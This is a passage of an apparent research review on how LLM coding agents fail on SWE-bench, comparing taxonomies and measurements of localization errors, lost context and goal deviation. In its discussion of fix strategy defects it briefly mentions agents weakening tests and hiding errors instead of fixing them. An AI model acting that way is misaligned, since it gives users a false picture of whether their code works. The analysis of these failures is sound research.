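The hand-read sample is small, so a study that measured many more runs automatically is a useful comparison. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,210 runs by OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, an agent that searches a structured map of the codebase. Of these runs, 1,052 failed.

They counted each thought, action and result as a separate step. They also checked whether the agent's patch changed every file that the reference patch changes.

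| Agent and task set | Average steps, solved | Average steps, failed | Standard deviation, solved | Standard deviation, failed | Failed runs with all the right files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | 61 | 80 | 47 | 61 | 79.8% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | 158 | 178 | 55 | 58 | 81.4% |
| Prometheus, Lite | 87 | 136 | 35 | 101 | 72.5% |
| OpenHands, Verified | 54 | 99 | 40 | 81 | 62.7% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 152 | 180 | 56 | 59 | 59.3% |
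| Prometheus, Verified | 147 | 221 | 74 | 134 | 67.1% |

About 70% of all failed runs changed the right files, while every agent did so in over 92% of its successful runs. The abstract's range of 72–81% for failed runs covers only Lite, and the range on Verified is 59–67%. Part of this difference may arise because a run that changes only one of two necessary files counts as a miss, and Lite excludes tasks whose reference patch changes several files. Most failed patches still missed at least one of the right functions.

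Localization errors may have become less common since then. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) read 243 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on 100 Verified tasks. They attributed only 17 (7%) to localization and 90 (37%) to the strategy or logic of the fix. But they labeled each run only by its earliest decisive error, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from checking which files a patch changes.

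Failed runs were longer on average than successful ones for every agent, but the gap differed widely between agents. On SWE-bench Verified, failed runs were 82.5% longer for OpenHands and 18.5% longer for SWE-agent. Run length also varied far more among failures than among successes for OpenHands and Prometheus, but about equally for SWE-agent. The agents ran on different models, so the scaffolds alone may not explain these differences.

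Longer runs fail more often, perhaps because the agent loses track of what it has done, but possibly because hard tasks take more steps and are also more likely to fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 Verified tasks. When they compared different agents' runs on the same task, shorter runs were more likely to fail. This comparison doesn't rule out differences between agents, since the better ones may be those that take more steps. Still, it is a good reason not to treat length as evidence of lost context, and not to stop a run just because it is long.

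### Sorting the subcategories by cause

The hand-made scheme is more detailed than the earlier lists, so more of its subcategories fit just one of the five kinds of failure. But 13 of the 25 could still describe more than one.

| Closest kind | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Wrong fix | Algorithm, control flow, boundary cases, data processing |
| Unverified assumption | Keywords, code cited in the issue, error trace, domain knowledge |
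| None of the five | Failed reproduction, inadequate checks, unproductive cycling, abandoned checks |
| Undecidable from the label | Issue misleading, issue interference, all three fix strategy defects, all four kinds of incomplete repair, misread output, blind switching, weakened checks, context amnesia |

The implementation defects are better evidence of wrong fixes than SWE-agent's "incorrect implementation" category, because their definition requires a sound overall repair strategy. They may still include some correct patches, since the 2025 scheme has no category for reasonable fixes that the tests reject. Jiang and colleagues judged 40 of their 243 failures (16.5%) to be such fixes, rejected because of unstated or overly strict requirements. One issue mentioned only a `TypeError`, but the hidden test also required the code to handle a `ValueError`.

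Incomplete repair is the largest undecidable category. Suppose an agent updates one class and leaves a related class unchanged. If it had read the related class and noted that it needed the same update, the failure is lost state. If it never looked for related classes, the failure is an unverified assumption. If it looked and wrongly decided that no change was needed, the failure is a wrong fix.

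The labels for fix strategy defects also leave the cause unclear. In django-13551, the agent's patch assumed that every user record has a field named `email`, which Django lets projects rename. The label is overfitting, but the cause could be an unverified assumption. In an evasive repair, the agent hides an error instead of fixing its cause. It may believe the error is harmless, or its objective may have changed from fixing the bug to making the error message disappear. Weakening a test is ambiguous for the same reason. The agent in django-16454 said its new test was more realistic, and if it believed this, its objective had not changed.

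When an issue contains a wrong suggestion, the agent may accept the reporter's diagnosis without checking it (an unverified assumption) or mistake the suggested change for the request itself (a misread task).

A misread test result only partly fits the definition of lost state. The correct result was in the log and the agent acted on a wrong version of it, but an agent that misreads a result immediately never had the correct belief. An agent that first writes that a test failed and later writes that it passed would be a clearer case.

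The counts for context amnesia don't separate lost state from changed objective, and the two can be hard to tell apart even in individual cases. In one run that Majgaonkar and colleagues describe, OpenHands had to fix a wrong answer in SymPy's division of polynomials. Early on, it wrongly blamed the handling of symbols, and its changes caused new and increasingly unrelated errors, which it tried to patch one after another. It was still trying to fix the original bug, though its last few steps alone could look like a changed objective.

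Jiang and colleagues put four of 243 failures in a category for tool failures and false beliefs about the state of the files. In the one they describe, GPT-5 correctly decided to sort a list of values and ran a text-replacement command to add the line. The command matched nothing, so the file didn't change, but it reported no error. When the test failed again, GPT-5 concluded that sorting those values had not been enough and moved to a worse fix. This is closer to an unverified assumption than to lost state, because GPT-5 had not forgotten anything it had seen.

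Both studies that labeled failures by hand therefore found few of this kind. Context amnesia accounts for 11 of the 448 labels given to the two agents in the 2025 study, or about 2.5%. These counts may be too low, because an annotator can easily miss an outdated belief that causes no error message. Jiang and colleagues also gave each run only one label, which hides any loss of state that came after a decisive mistake.

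## Two taxonomies that label lost context and changed goals separately

In the study that examined 150 issues by hand, the label "context amnesia" covered agents that lost track of either the state of the code or their original objective. Two taxonomies from 2025 separate these failures. TRAIL, which takes part of its data from SWE-bench, has one label for context handling and another for goal deviation. MAST has separate labels for lost conversation history and task derailment. It covers multi-agent systems, some of which work on software.

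### The TRAIL error tree

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) published 148 traces (trajectories in a standard logging format) with errors marked by hand. Most come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, and the rest from SWE-bench Lite. Annotators went through each trace span by span (a span is one recorded operation, such as a call to the language model or to a tool). For every error, they noted the span, category, evidence, description and impact (low, medium or high).

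The categories form a tree with three main branches:

- Reasoning errors cover hallucinations (in language alone or about tools), information processing (poor retrieval, misinterpreted tool output), decision making (misidentified problem, wrong tool) and output generation (formatting errors, instruction non-compliance).
- System execution errors cover configuration (faulty tool definitions, environment setup), failed requests to outside services (rate limits, authentication, service errors, missing resources) and resource management (exhausted memory, timeouts).
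- Planning and coordination errors cover context management (context handling failures, resource abuse) and task management (goal deviation, task orchestration).

Another category, which has no subdivisions, covers domain-specific errors. Six of the labels concern whether an agent lost track of something or changed its goal. The definitions in quotation marks are the exact wording Deshpande and colleagues gave to model judges.

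| Label | Definition | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Context handling failures | "includes window overflow and state tracking or forgetting important context" | Lost state |
| Resource abuse | "Called the tool excessively due to memory issues" | Lost state, if memory is really the cause |
| Goal deviation | "The system deviated from the task or the subtask" | Changed objective or misread task |
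| Instruction non-compliance | "Failed to perform the task provided and instead did something else" | Changed objective or misread task |
| Incorrect problem identification | The agent misunderstood the whole task or the step at hand | Misread task |
| Tool output misinterpretation | The agent made assumptions about a tool's output or used it in the wrong context | Unverified assumption, or none of the five |

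"Context handling failures" is closer to lost state than any category in the earlier lists, but it also includes context window overflow, which is not in itself lost state.

"Goal deviation" can also cover a misread task, because the label doesn't require that the agent started on the right one. Deshpande and colleagues explain the label more narrowly, writing that a misconfigured environment or a hallucination can distract an agent, and that poor recovery often leads it away from its goal. That would be a changed objective, as in the django-17084 run, where an unrelated setup error drew the agent away from the issue. But an agent that does something other than its task also fits "instruction non-compliance", which is on a different branch of the taxonomy.

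The tree has no label for a wrong fix. In the `skip_blank` example, an agent that understands the bug but writes `any` instead of `all` has not misread a tool's output, forgotten anything or strayed from its task. An annotator would have to use the domain-specific category or record no error.

### The SWE-bench runs and their annotators

The SWE-bench portion has 31 traces with 1,010 spans. Annotators found 256 errors, about eight per trace, compared with about five per trace for GAIA. Deshpande and colleagues do not state how many of the 256 were context handling failures or goal deviations. Across both benchmarks, formatting errors and instruction non-compliance account for 353 of 841 errors (42%).

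A count for these runs would be weak evidence about ordinary coding agents anyway, because the researchers set up the agent partly to produce context errors. They limited how much output it could print and used prompts that forced it to explore. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a Python interpreter and gitingest, a library that turns a repository into one long text. It had to search this text for the relevant code, then return a patch as its final answer.

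The prompt gave the agent no editor for changing files step by step, so the agent had little chance to edit a file and later act on the old version. In other scaffolds, that is the easiest form of lost state to recognize. The agent could still forget what it had read or which instructions it had received.

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled the traces. Each SWE-bench trace took about 40 minutes to annotate, plus four 20-minute rounds of checking. To measure agreement, reviewers examined 444 spans from 30 of these traces and changed 25 of them (5.63%). Deshpande and colleagues call this high agreement, but the rate of changes is a weaker test than Cohen's kappa. Reviewers who see an existing label may accept it even if they would have chosen another, and a span in which nobody found an error counts as agreement. Only 192 spans in the SWE-bench portion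 contain an error, so if the changes mostly affected those spans, reviewers revised roughly one in eight of them.

A third of the changes involved resource abuse, the label whose definition includes memory problems. No other label accounted for more. Elsewhere, Deshpande and colleagues write that repeated tool calls reflect shortcomings in planning, context management and tool use, so an annotator who finds the same call ten times has to decide whether memory was the cause. The agent's prompt also forbade it to repeat a tool call with exactly the same parameters, which means the repetition could count as instruction non-compliance too, at least in the everyday sense of the term.

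### A context label tested against its trace

In one annotated SWE-bench trace, the agent loaded a repository with gitingest and printed the entire output. The annotator labelled this a medium-impact context handling failure because the system instructions prohibited printing more than 500 characters.

The cited evidence consists of the agent's two lines of code and the rule they broke, which doesn't establish that the agent had forgotten the rule. The agent might also have ignored the limit, or made an unverified assumption that the output would be short. If the agent had written earlier in the run that it must keep its output under 500 characters, and had then printed only short excerpts, the later printout would look more like forgetting. Even then, the agent could have decided that breaking the rule was worth it.

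A better argument for the label is that printing a whole repository can fill the context window, and TRAIL's definition includes window overflow. On this reading, the annotator was describing what the printout could do to the context rather than why the agent made it. The label would then be reasonable, but it would not be evidence of lost state.

"Instruction non-compliance" fits at least as well. Deshpande and colleagues introduce it by noting that language models often struggle to follow complex or ambiguous instructions, and breaking a print limit is a clear example. Its formal definition fits less well, because the agent had not abandoned the task for something else. Counting this trace as forgetting would require guessing the cause.

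Another published example contains a clearer mistaken belief. The agent's code treated a variable called `tree` as a list of file paths, but the variable held a single string, so the code printed one letter per line, starting with the letters of "Directory structure". The agent also wrote that the variable did not seem to contain file paths as expected. The annotator called this statement a hallucination, saying the agent had no evidence for it. But if the agent wrote it after seeing the letters, it had good evidence and was correcting an unverified assumption.

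Both labels are debatable, but the annotators recorded the span and evidence for each error, so readers can judge the labels. The 11 context amnesia labels from the hand-read study have no such published record, so readers can't divide them into cases of forgotten code and cases of lost objectives.

### How well models find these errors

Deshpande and colleagues also gave the traces to eight language models and asked them to find the errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the category and the location of 18.3% of the errors on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. Three of the models, o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not process the SWE-bench traces because these exceeded their context windows. The average SWE-bench trace was over 600,000 tokens (word fragments) long in its raw format.

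The researchers also gave each model an F1 score for each category. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors the model finds with the share of its reported errors that are real.

| Model | Context handling failures | Goal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| o1, GPT-4.1 and two Llama 4 models | 0.00 | 0.05 or less |

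Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0.18 can only come from GAIA, because the SWE-bench traces were too long for it. So none of the models showed any ability to recognize a context handling failure in a coding run.

One possible reason is that goal deviation is easier to see. A judge can compare the task at the top of the trace with what the agent is doing at any later point. To detect forgetting, the judge has to find the earlier passage the agent forgot, which could be anywhere in several hundred thousand tokens. But Deshpande and colleagues also note that many categories have very few examples. With only a handful of context failures, a few misses would be enough for a score of zero.

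These models date from early 2025, and current ones may do much better, so the result is more useful for interpreting the older studies that relied on model judges. If those judges had the same weakness, they would have missed lost context more often than changed goals, even with a label for each.

### MAST and its modes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several language-model agents divide up the work and message each other. They derived 14 failure modes from a close reading of about 150 traces and named the set the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They then used a model judge to help apply the modes to a larger set of 1,642 traces. A trace can have several modes, and the percentages below are shares of all labels, not of traces.

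| Mode | Definition | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a step that it has already completed | 15.7% |
| Disobeying the task specification | An agent does not keep to the constraints or requirements of the task | 11.8% |
| Task derailment | An agent departs from the intended objective or focus of the task | 7.4% |
| Premature termination | The work ends before the agents have exchanged all the necessary information or met the objectives | 6.2% |
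| Loss of conversation history | Part of the context unexpectedly disappears, and an agent disregards recent messages and returns to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again without good reason, possibly losing the progress made so far | 2.2% |

Four of the seven systems worked on software. HyperAgent, in which separate agents plan, search, edit and run code, attempted tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Its most common failures were step repetition and incorrect verification. ChatDev, MetaGPT and OpenManus worked on ProgramDev, a set of requests for small programs such as a chess game. The other three systems worked on problems such as grade-school mathematics or everyday tasks in simulated apps. Because only HyperAgent had to repair a large codebase that other people had written, the overall shares are weak evidence about failures on SWE-bench.

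The labels have better support than TRAIL's. Three annotators independently labelled small batches of traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until Cohen's kappa reached 0.88. Annotators later reached 0.79 on systems and benchmarks that the researchers had not used to build the taxonomy. The judge, OpenAI's o1 with worked examples in its prompt, reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. It also matched 94% of the human decisions, but this figure is less informative because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a judge that rarely reported any would still be right most of the time.

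These figures each combine all 14 modes. Loss of conversation history accounts for less than 3% of labels, so it may rarely have appeared in the small batches used to measure agreement. The annotators could have disagreed about it every time without much effect on the overall kappa.

It is unclear from the table whether agents change their goals more often than they lose context, because the comparison depends heavily on how many of the repeated steps came from forgetting. Derailment accounts for 7.4% of labels and lost history for 2.8%. But if one in three repeated steps came from forgetting, forgetting would account for about 8% of all labels, slightly more than derailment. As with goal deviation, some of the derailments may also be misread tasks.

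Cemri and colleagues warn that failures with different causes can look alike in these systems. If an agent acts without a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored it, or the system may have dropped it from the context. In HyperAgent, for example, an editing agent might use the wrong function name because the searching agent never passed on the right one. Whether this counts as lost state depends on whether the researcher is studying the whole system, which had the correct name, or the editing agent, which never saw it.

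*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy, treats this as a property of the system's design. It covers agents that belong to different parties and keep private contexts. It has no counterpart for loss of conversation history, conversation reset or step repetition, on the grounds that these modes presuppose a shared process. This is plausible for the loss or reset of a conversation that several agents share, but less so for step repetition, since SWE-agent-LM-32B often repeated the same command ten or more times while working alone.

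### What a repeated step says about memory

MAST's definition of step repetition mentions several possible causes, including poor tracking of state, unclear instructions and failure to recognize that a step is complete. One run can also receive overlapping labels. For example, a HyperAgent run on a Matplotlib bug (matplotlib-23563) has labels for both step repetition and conversation reset.

An agent can repeat the same command for different reasons. Suppose an agent working on the `skip_blank` bug opens `cells.py` at step 3 and again at step 15. If it writes at step 15 that it has not yet checked how the library stores empty cells, it has forgotten what it read. If it writes that it wants to look at the conversion code again because its last two patches failed, it remembers the file but has no better idea. If the scaffold has removed the earlier listing, reopening the file is a sensible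 way to recover the information.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, measured repetition without trying to name its cause. They turned 4,000 runs by SWE-agent and OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified into graphs. Each distinct action, including its arguments, is a point with an arrow to the next action, so an agent that repeats an action returns to an earlier point. This is more precise than the SWE-smith count, which did not distinguish between the files an agent was viewing. Unresolved runs had larger graphs and more returns than resolved ones. But on django-10973, SWE-agent with the model Devstral Small made the same failed edit twice in a row and still solved the task.

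The graphs leave out the agents' thoughts, so they can't show whether an agent forgot something or had no ideas. The study also tested a monitor that tracked the graph during the run. When it detected a problem, it sent the agent a message and sometimes returned the run to an earlier point. This improved resolution rates on problematic tasks by 6.9% to 23.5%, depending on the model. In the SWE-smith experiment, by contrast, forcing the model to choose a different command did not help.

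Liu, Chen and colleagues had the monitor both point out the problem and suggest a change of strategy, so its success doesn't show that the agents had forgotten what they had already tried. The suggestion would also help an agent that remembered everything but had run out of ideas. A better test of forgetting would give some agents only a list of their previous attempts and others only a new suggestion, then compare how often each group recovered.

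## How often agents fail to find the code that needs changing

Forgetting can explain an edit in the wrong place only if the agent had already seen the right code. In *TRAJEVAL*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of them at AWS AI Labs, measured how often agents see the right code by comparing 16,758 trajectories with the reference patches. The runs come from seven models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models) in three scaffolds: SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, which gives the model only a shell. The tasks are the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 382 in PolyBench Verified, a benchmark with issues in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

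### Precision and recall at three stages

Kim and colleagues treat the files and functions that the reference patch modifies as the ones the agent needed. *Precision* is the share of the files or functions the agent reached that were needed, and *recall* is the share of the needed files or functions that the agent reached. A program calculates both for the files the agent viewed (search), the functions that appeared in its tool output (read) and the functions it edited (edit).

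Suppose the reference patch changes two functions in one file. The agent opens eight files, including the right one, and sees 40 functions, including both that the patch changes. It then edits three functions, one of which is among those two.

| Stage | Needed | Reached | Needed and reached | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (files viewed) | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Read (functions displayed) | 2 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
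| Edit (functions edited) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The low precision in this example is typical. SWE-agent's precision on Verified averaged 0.12 for search, 0.05 for read and 0.25 for edit. Kim and colleagues call this over-exploration, but an agent often has to read the code around a bug to understand it, and the reference patch doesn't record what the developers read. Recall predicted which runs succeeded much better than precision did.

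The program gives each failed run the first label that applies:

1. Search: search recall is below 0.5.
2. Read: read recall is below 0.5.
3. Edit-Target: edit recall is below 0.5.
4. Edit-Quality: recall is at least 0.5 at every stage.

The run in the example has an edit recall of exactly 0.5, so its label is Edit-Quality. It counts as having edited the right place even though the agent missed half of the functions it needed to change, which may be the only reason it failed. The program also collects functions from every edit action in the log, so an agent that edits the right function and later undoes the edit still gets credit for it.

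The program may also fail to recognize a function that the agent did read. If the agent prints lines from the middle of a long function, the output may not include the function's name. Because the rule checks reading before editing, this run could get the label Read even if the agent went on to edit the right function.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The table shows the labels for SWE-agent's failed runs on SWE-bench Verified.

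| Model | Labelled failures | Search | Read | Edit-Target | Edit-Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 163 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 162 | 8.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 187 | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 231 | 11.7% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 249 | 17.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 362 | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
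| Qwen3-8B | 253 | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |

The five stronger models edited at least half of the right functions in about two thirds of their failures. Those attempts failed for other reasons, such as faulty logic or a later edit that ruined a good one. The two weakest models edited at least half of the right functions in fewer than half of their failures, and Qwen3-8B often never opened the right files.

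The results for Qwen3-8B are less certain than those for the other models. It solved 13.2% of the 500 tasks, which would leave 434 failures, but only 253 have a label. The other models have smaller gaps between the number of failures and the number of labels.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers GPT-5's Edit-Quality share from 68.1% to 55.8% and raises its Search share from 6.7% to 18.4%. As Kim and colleagues point out, this changes the labels, not the agent's behavior. When a fix is in a single file, search recall is either 0 or 1, so the threshold makes no difference. The roughly 19 runs that count as Search failures only at 0.7 must therefore all have needed changes in several files, and GPT-5 had seen only some of those files.

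A broader definition of the needed code changes the results even more. Kim and colleagues added the functions that directly call the modified ones or are called by them, and the files containing those added functions. Average search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29, and almost all failures became Search failures. The models' ranking stayed the same. The percentages therefore describe how often agents reached the code the developers changed, which may be less than the code an agent needs to understand.

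The Edit-Quality share may be too high, judging by another of the study's labels. Kim and colleagues sorted SWE-agent's 914 Edit-Quality failures on Verified by what had gone wrong and classed 17.6% as mislocalized within the right file ("wrong function in file"), although by the recall measure these runs had edited at least half of the right functions. Some agents may have edited the right function but made their main change in another. But the label is also the default when an agent made few edits, the edits had little text in common with the reference patch, and no other label applied. If all the runs with this label were in fact mislocalized, the share of failures that reached the right functions would fall from 57% to 47% across the seven models.

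The scaffold can also make a difference. GPT-5's Edit-Quality share on Verified is about 68% in all three scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder-480B's is 66.8% in SWE-agent but 39.5% in LiveSWEAgent, where 40.3% of its failures are Read failures. This may be because the model navigates less well with only a shell, or because the program detects fewer functions in raw shell output.

More recent models almost always find at least one right file. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on Verified in mini-swe-agent, another scaffold with only a shell. The agents inspected at least one file from the reference patch in 96.6% to 99.4% of all runs, successful or not. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 133 tasks but missed every reference file in only about five runs, so this happened in at most 4% of its failures. This test is more lenient than Kim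 and colleagues' rule, because finding one of three files is enough to pass.

### More localization failures on other benchmarks

On PolyBench, 47.0% of SWE-agent's failures are Search failures and 25.0% are Read failures. Only 19.3% are Edit-Quality failures, compared with 56.9% on Verified. Qwen3-8B accounts for part of this difference, since it never used the editing tools on PolyBench and 99.2% of its failures there were in Search. Without Qwen3-8B, the Edit-Quality share on PolyBench is still about 24%.

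GPT-5 changes the most between benchmarks at the reading stage. Read failures are its most common kind on PolyBench, at 41.3% of its failures, but make up only 4.3% on Verified. In these runs, GPT-5 usually opened the right files, but the program did not detect the needed functions in the output. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to multilingual repositories being harder to navigate. That is plausible, but nearly half of the Edit-Quality failures they examined on PolyBench were in Python, and the benchmarks also differ in their repositories and issues. The program may also be worse at recognizing functions in partial Java or TypeScript listings. Comparing the four stages by language would help separate these explanations.

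*LoLBench* (2026) also found that agents had more trouble with localization on long tasks in large software systems. The study attributed the failures of 28 agents to phases of the work, dividing a failure between phases if it had several causes. Localization accounted for the largest share of failures for 19 agents, and editing for the other nine. The most common problem was that agents missed related code in other modules. With the same four models, Codex and mini-SWE-agent both had more localization failures than Claude Code, so these failures depend partly on the scaffold.

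SWE-bench issues often mention function names, error traces or files, which makes the code that needs changing easier to find. Shi and colleagues had a model rewrite the 500 Verified issues to remove such clues while keeping the description of the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 73.4% to 68.4%. The low rate of Search failures on Verified may therefore not hold for vaguer bug reports.

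### Valid fixes in other places

Comparing a run with a single reference patch penalizes agents that fix the bug somewhere else. For example, a developer might repair a function, while an agent repairs the code that calls it. If the agent's approach is sound but has a small mistake, the run fails and gets the label Edit-Target, even though the agent chose a reasonable location.

Kim and colleagues reply that successful agents mostly agree on where to make changes. In 93.7% of 350 tasks that two or more models had solved, all the successful models modified exactly the same functions, and in the rest they had at least one function in common. But in some successful runs with an edit recall of zero, the agent had fixed the bug by changing entirely different code.

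This reply has a selection bias. Several models solved each of the 350 tasks, so these tasks are probably easier than average and more likely to have one obvious place for the fix. The failure labels matter most for tasks that few or no models solved, which have few or no successful patches to compare. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure agreement on the unsolved tasks. They argue that SWE-bench issues have well-defined solutions that tests can verify, but tests check behavior, and changes in different parts of the code can produce the same behavior.

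The models may also agree for reasons unrelated to the bug. Five of the seven belong to the Qwen3 family. Shi and colleagues note that SWE-bench may overlap with the models' training data, and a model trained on the developers' patch would tend to change the same functions.

Other studies found less agreement. Shi and colleagues compared successful patches that the same model wrote for the same Verified task with and without suggested locations. The patches changed different files in 11.6% of 1,095 cases and different lines in 39.3%. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, only 28% to 32% of successful patches on Verified modified every function that the reference patch modified. By contrast, Kim and colleagues report that only 8.6% of successful runs had an edit recall below 0.8.

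These last two figures are hard to reconcile. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that agents often fix a bug by adding a new function or changing a related one. This doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because in about 60% of Shi and colleagues' cases, successful patches changed exactly the same lines. Part of the difference probably comes from how the programs identify functions. Kim and colleagues take function names from the header lines in a patch, which Git fills with the last function that starts before the displayed lines. A change near the top of a function can therefore be listed under the function above it. Also, the reference patches for 8.2% of Verified tasks change no existing function, so function recall can't be measured on those tasks.

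An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a fix can work outside the code that the reference patch changes. They read 40 runs in which the agent was given only locations that the patch doesn't change. In 23 of these, the agent kept its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of the 23 passed the official tests. The sample is small and includes runs on Java bugs from another benchmark. Still, the result suggests that some failed runs labeled as mislocalized had chosen a workable place for the fix.

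### Telling agents where the fix belongs

If most failures happened because agents couldn't find the code that needs changing, telling them where it is should prevent most failures. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna by adding locations from the reference patch to the task.

| Tasks | No help | Right files | Right functions or classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
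| Verified, location clues removed | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 221 bug tasks | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.8% |

The gains range from 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. On the original Verified issues, giving the model the exact functions or classes raised its success rate by 2.8 points, a net reduction of about one failure in ten. Each setting had only one run per task, so the smallest gains could be chance. The locations also come from the reference patch, so they would not help an agent whose approach required changes elsewhere. The results are still consistent with the high Edit-Quality shares, since most of this model's failures on Verified remain when it is given the locations.

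A description of the bug's cause, without its location, helped more on Verified, raising the success rate to 77.8%. A model that could see the reference patch wrote these descriptions. It was told not to include locations or fixes, but an accurate description of the cause can still reveal much of the solution.

Kim and colleagues had the scaffold add a message confirming that code was relevant whenever GPT-5 viewed a file or function from the reference patch. The agent had to find the code by itself, and the message didn't include the function's name or the change needed. GPT-5's success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points. It had already been viewing at least one correct file in 490 of the 500 tasks, so it probably benefited less from finding new code than from knowing that it could stop searching.

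This method requires the reference patch, which nobody has for a new bug, so Kim and colleagues also tried confirming any file that at least three of the six other models had viewed. Only about half of these files were in the reference patch. GPT-5 solved 39 tasks it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. The net gain of 3.0 points could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

### When a mislocalized edit could be lost state

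Search and Read failures make up 28% of SWE-agent's labelled failures on SWE-bench Verified. When a fix involves only one or two files or functions, a recall below 0.5 means the agent saw none of them, so it is more likely to have assumed a location without checking than to have forgotten code it had seen. It could have forgotten something else, such as an error message that named the right file, but recall doesn't measure that.

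Agents often correct a mistaken assumption about which files need changing. When Shi and colleagues suggested only wrong files, the agents usually started with them. On SWE-bench Verified, between 42% and 96% of the agents that started with these files later reached a right one, depending on the model and the source of the suggestions.

Lost state is a more plausible explanation for Edit-Target failures, where the agent saw at least half of the needed functions but edited fewer than half. These account for 15% of SWE-agent's labelled failures on Verified and 21% of GPT-5's. But an agent can leave the right function unedited for several reasons, as two versions of the invented `skip_blank` bug show. In both, the agent opens `reader.py` at step 2 and sees `is_blank`, the function that needs the fix.

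- At step 20, one agent writes that the library has no check for blank rows, and adds one in a new file. This contradicts the listing from step 2, so it is lost state.
- At step 20, another agent writes that `is_blank` drops rows of zeros because `cells.py` turns the text "0" into a number. It changes `cells.py` to keep "0" as text. Rows of zeros now stay, because Python treats any non-empty text as true, but calculations on the table break. This agent remembers `is_blank` correctly and has written a wrong fix in a bad place.

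Both runs have a read recall of 1 and an edit recall of 0. Only the agents' thoughts distinguish them, and Kim and colleagues' measurements don't use the thoughts.

The published examples look more like the second agent. Kim and colleagues manually inspected ten PolyBench runs in which the agent had read the right file but never edited it. In six, the agent viewed the file 5.2 times on average, then decided the fix belonged in a neighboring module. These are probably mistaken diagnoses, since an agent that keeps returning to a file is unlikely to have forgotten it. For a bug in Django's `bulk_create`, for instance, the cause was in `query.py`, but the agent edited `postgresql/operations.py`. In the other four runs, the agent viewed the file several times, wrote only scripts to reproduce the bug, and submitted an empty or unrelated patch.

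These ten runs are labeled Edit-Quality, which is odd because an agent that never edited the right file shouldn't have an edit recall of 0.5 or more. The program may match functions by name alone and so count a function with the same name in another file as correct. Counting Edit-Target failures would therefore miss some runs in which the agent saw the right code but didn't edit it.

Lost state is most likely to go unnoticed when a fix requires changes in several places. In django-11400, the developers modified four functions across three files. GPT-5 saw all of them, but its edit recall was only 0.33. Kim and colleagues conclude that it understood the problem but did not make the change everywhere it was needed. As with the incomplete repairs in the hand-read study, this is lost state only if GPT-5 had noted earlier that the other functions also needed the change. Lost state could also explain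 some failures outside the Edit-Target group, such as an Edit-Quality failure in which the agent edited only one of the two functions that needed changing.

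## Agents that write the right fix and then destroy it

In 914 of its failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent edited at least half of the functions that needed changing, according to TRAJEVAL's stage metrics. Kim and colleagues sorted these runs into five themes by what went wrong. The largest is *coherence collapse*, in which an agent reaches the correct code and then overwrites its own work or keeps changing it without making progress.

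| Theme | Meaning | SWE-bench Verified (914 runs) | PolyBench Verified (455 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence collapse | The agent reaches the right code, then spoils or repeatedly reworks its fix | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Semantic error | The edit is in the right place but has the wrong logic | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Intra-file mislocalization | The edit is in the right file but the wrong function | 17.6% | 16.9% |
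| Scope/completeness | The fix covers only part of what the task needs | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Execution gap | The agent reads the right file but never tries to edit it | 1.8% | 8.6% |

Coherence collapse has two subtypes. In *confused thrashing* (29.1% of the 914 runs), the agent makes several attempts, none of which converges on a fix. In *near-correct corrupted* (10.6%, or 97 runs), the agent writes something close to the reference patch, then overwrites it or adds a change that breaks it. The two subtypes make up about 17% and 6% of all 1,607 labelled failures on Verified, which include those where the agent never reached the right functions.

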